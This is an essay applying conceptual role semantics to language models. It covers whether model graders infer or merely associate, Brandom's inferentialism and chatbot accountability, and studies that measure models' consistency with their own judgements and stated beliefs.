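Suppose a language model grading an answer writes, "This answer is misleading, so readers will underestimate the risk of falls." If a person wrote this, we would assume she had inferred the second part from the first. But the model may only have produced two clauses that often occur together in human writing. Conceptual role semantics is about how a thinker reasons, so if the model isn't reasoning, its word "misleading" may have no conceptual role, even if its outputs closely match a person's.

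This problem is more serious for some versions of the theory than for others. For Block, a role is a pattern of causes and dispositions, so a model has one if its internal states affect one another in the right way. For Brandom, someone who calls an answer misleading takes on a commitment, which other people can ask her to justify. A model could have all the right dispositions without being answerable to anyone.

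### What makes a step an inference?

Even on the causal version, not every step from one thought to another is an inference. Thinking of salt may make you think of pepper, but you haven't concluded anything about pepper. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, discuss several accounts of the difference:

- Paul Boghossian thinks that someone who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion.
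- Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require only a built-in rule that responds to the structure of thoughts, such as one that leads from "X is F" and "If X is F, then X is G" to "X is G", whatever F and G are.
- Cameron Buckner thinks that an inference can be a sophisticated association. Lions usually leave giraffes alone because they kick, but some have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack.

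Gottlieb and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on choosing between these accounts. If you eat lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and then vomit, the smell may make you feel sick for years, even after you learn that someone had poisoned that particular fish. An association like this weakens if you keep meeting the smell without the sickness (extinction), or if you come to link the smell with something pleasant (counterconditioning). An inference, by contrast, can change as soon as you are given a good reason to change it.

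They argue that a language model can be changed in much the same ways as an association. A model trained only on the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will continue "sleep" with "furiously". It loses this habit through extinction, once it has read enough text where other words follow "sleep". If human graders give low scores to "That's a stupid question", the model stops saying it through counterconditioning. Developers can also make a model's choice of words more random, but this doesn't target any particular step in its thinking.

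Chatting seems to be an exception. If we tell a model grader that the answer about the sleeping pill leaves out the falls, it may change its label at once. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that chatting doesn't change the model's weights. They hold that you can act on a reason only if you believe it, and that any beliefs a model has must be in its weights. So they think a model can't come to believe something during a chat or act on it as a reason. They conclude that if language models think at all, they probably only associate.

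This argument relies heavily on where a model keeps its beliefs. But someone adding up a bill uses a subtotal as a reason for the total, even if she forgets it a minute later. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, so it isn't obvious why a model's judgement about the text it is processing couldn't serve as a reason. And if Buckner is right, a step can be both an association and an inference.

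Gottlieb and colleagues are more convincing when they reply to Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argue that ChatGPT doesn't think because thinkers are mostly rational and ChatGPT's inferences, if it made any, would be bad ones. They point out that a bad inference is still an inference. A grader that concludes "not misleading" from "every sentence is true" may be reasoning badly, but that is no evidence that it isn't reasoning.

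### Does Brandom's theory suit language models?

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits language models better than its rivals. If the meaning of a sentence were the conditions under which it is true, they say, we would have to conclude that models produce meaningless sentences, which they find counterintuitive. Brandom explains meaning through norms that govern speakers, not through the contents of their minds, so we could apply his theory without first deciding whether models have intentions. Arai and Tsugawa find such norms in the training of models on human ratings, and propose that truth for a model is a matter of consensus. They admit that the theory fits less well with how models compute, since it is about sentences and models work with vectors.

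Their first argument won't persuade Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who accept that models' outputs are meaningless. Their second leaves out the harder question of whether anybody has undertaken a commitment. Brandom's theory still requires this, though it may let us stay neutral about whether a model has a mind. Consensus also seems to be the wrong standard for a grader, since people who don't know about an unpublished trial may all agree and be wrong.

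Arai and Tsugawa credit Vladimír Havlík with suggesting earlier that inferentialism suits language models. In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) argues that models understand language and don't just simulate understanding. He is answering John Searle, who imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a manual for arranging Chinese characters and gives replies that convince native speakers. Searle concluded that a computer has syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (meanings for them). Havlík replies that even a system following the manual has to identify each symbol and its place among the others. He calls this information "minimal semantic contents" and concludes that there is no sharp line between syntax and semantics.

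A pocket calculator also has to identify symbols and their places, so these contents are minimal. They are a better start on Block's version of the theory, where a symbol could gain more of a role as it connects with more of the system's other states. They don't help with Brandom's version, because people don't ask calculators to justify their answers.

### Who answers for what a chatbot says?

In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) argues that the problem of how symbols get connected to the world arises for language only if we assume a questionable theory of meaning. As Floridi and colleagues report his view, training on human feedback already involves models in norm-governed practices, so the models' words have meaning through use. This is somewhat plausible, since graders mark an answer as wrong, not just unusual, and the model changes accordingly. On Sellars's account,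 children also learn a language's rules through training.

Floridi and colleagues reply that people use models within these practices, but the models don't take part. A participant who gets a low mark can ask why and dispute it, whereas a low reward simply changes the model's parameters. They also argue that a model can't be responsible for its outputs, so the people who design, operate and use it are. This fits a case they use mainly to illustrate false outputs. In 2024, a tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about the airline's refund policy for bereaved travellers.

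An airline can also be liable for what a human clerk tells a customer, so its liability here doesn't show that the chatbot made no claim. The clerk differs from the chatbot in other ways, since her manager can demand an explanation and she can lose her job. A chatbot can at least produce an explanation when a customer asks for one, and can withdraw what it said. Floridi and colleagues look mainly at rewards during training, but conversation is a better place to look for giving and asking for reasons. They also say that commitments require conscious agency. Arai and Tsugawa read Brandom as not requiring this, so the two papers disagree about the theory as well as the models.

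Brandom uses "scorekeeping" to mean keeping track of what each speaker is committed and entitled to. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that when a person talks to a language model, only the person keeps score, though the model's sentences affect that scorekeeping. If a woman asks a chatbot about her father's sleeping pill, she decides whether its answer is correct and whether to treat it as a reason to give him the pill, and people bear the responsibility for what happens next.

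This seems wrong as a description of behaviour. The language model in Allen's experiment kept track of an expert's commitments and challenged them. But Fenoglio's criterion for undertaking a commitment is "positional", not behavioural. A speaker must be in a position where others can challenge and sanction her, and where she bears the consequences if they stop accepting her word. A test of ability could not show that a model is in such a position, just as a test of legal knowledge could not show that someone is a judge.

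Fenoglio says more capable models won't change this, but leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the right position. Suppose a government licensed medical chatbots and withdrew the licence of any that misled patients. People would then have a way to challenge and sanction a chatbot. It is harder to say whether the chatbot would bear the consequences, since we don't know whether losing a licence could matter to it.

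### Standing by what follows

Researchers can measure whether a model accepts the consequences of its own claims. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) treat an assertion as creating obligations. For example, a model that asserts that Paris is the capital of France can't coherently deny that Paris is a city.

Researchers gave models 300 problems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each basic inference in a proof derived a conclusion from at most five earlier statements, and a program checked whether the conclusion followed. For each of the nine best models, the researchers picked one invalid basic inference from every proof that contained any, and asked the same model separately whether the conclusion followed.

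The models rejected all of their own bad steps and gave correct counterexamples. Each model's average difficulty rating for its errors was below 2 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5. In one proof, GPT-5.2 had inferred "A15" from "A16 or A15". When asked about this step alone, it consistently answered that the conclusion didn't follow.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou turn these results into an epistemic stability index. If x is the share of a model's proofs that conflict with its separate judgements, then

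index = 1 − log(1 + 5x) / log 6

The index is 1 if there are no conflicts and 0 if every proof has one. These are the results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Proofs with a rejected step, out of 300 | Share | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |

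The logarithm makes the first few conflicts lower the index most, so the index isn't a probability. The paper nevertheless interprets GPT-5.2's index of 0.62 as a nearly 40 per cent chance that a proof will conflict with the model's own judgements. The actual figure is 19 per cent. The paper also says that most of the nine models contradict themselves in more than half their proofs, but only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do.

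Even the raw shares may be too low. A model also contradicts itself if it rejects a valid step it wrote, but the calculation includes only the bad steps. When GPT-5.2 checked other proofs, it wrongly found fault with 12 per cent of the correct ones. On the other hand, one bad line spoils a proof, and GPT-5.2 made a logical error in only about 1 line in 110.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou say that a competent mathematician wouldn't make such elementary mistakes, but they didn't test any mathematicians. People do make slips in long calculations that they would recognise at once if they saw the line by itself. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a mind can have a built-in rule and still break it, so the results are compatible with the models having the right rule for "or" and failing to apply it in a long proof.

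The same method could help a tester distinguish a slip from a different concept. Suppose a model grader labels the pill answer "not misleading". If it also answers, when asked separately, that three true sentences couldn't mislead anyone, its mistake is stable and it probably uses "misleading" differently from us. If it answers that leaving out the falls would mislead readers, it probably has much of the human concept and failed to use it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that a model can also correct unstable mistakes more easily by checking its own work.

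### Stated beliefs and choices

A concept's role also includes its effects on action. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether models act on the beliefs they state. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

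Each model answered 16 separate questions about every case. Three asked how likely something was, such as the patient having kidney disease, and 13 asked for a decision. Some of the decisions were equivalent for anyone who weighs gains and losses by their probability:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient.
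- Accept or decline a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

If a model puts the probability at 40 per cent, it should answer yes to all three. For example, the bet would gain it an average of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points.

Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision,

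log(P(yes) / P(no)) = a + b · log(z / (1 − z))

where a and b are fixed for that question and b is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated z for new cases from the likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put about 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve them.

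For the best models, a single stated probability was over 90 per cent as useful for prediction as all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest model.

So a capable model's stated probabilities are a good guide to its choices, at least in one-off decisions like these. Every question included an instruction to reason before answering, which may have helped the model be consistent, because it could write down an estimate and compare it with the threshold. A belief can guide a choice in this way too, but a grader that outputs a label without reasoning first might be less consistent.

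Smolin and Wilder also had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five times, and took five probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. The models' decisions also generally fitted estimates from the same piece of reasoning better than estimates from another. The weights were the same throughout, so something that works like a belief can change with the text in the model's context. This counts against Gottlieb and colleagues' claim that a model's beliefs can only be in its weights, although they could deny that these temporary states are beliefs.

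A model can be consistent without having the human concept, just as it can recognise its own examples without having it. A grader that uses "misleading" to mean "contains a false statement" would refuse to bet that the pill answer is misleading, and that choice would fit its stated belief.

### What the measurements can't settle

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. The sceptic could also deny that models have commitments. To find out what the sceptic is denying, we can use Chalmers's method and forbid the words "belief", "commitment" and "inference".

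The two sides might still disagree about whether a grader would draw the usual conclusions from "misleading" in a long task, or whether it would change its label for a good reason but not for a bad one. Experiments can settle both questions, and on Block's version of the theory these facts largely determine whether the grader's word has the right role. Researchers might also find out whether the grader applies a general rule, as the accounts of inference require, or relies on similar examples, but they would have to examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

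Even if they agreed about all of this, they could still disagree about whether the grader is conscious, which is a real question, but one these experiments don't test. They could also disagree about who should compensate a patient who fell after trusting an answer that the grader had passed, a legal and moral question that a higher stability index wouldn't answer. If they agreed about those questions too, and one still insisted that the grader had no commitments, they would be disagreeing only about what "commitment" means.

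A developer can work out what to conclude from the grader's labels without resolving that last disagreement. She still has to decide who will be responsible for the labels, and currently that must be a person or a company.
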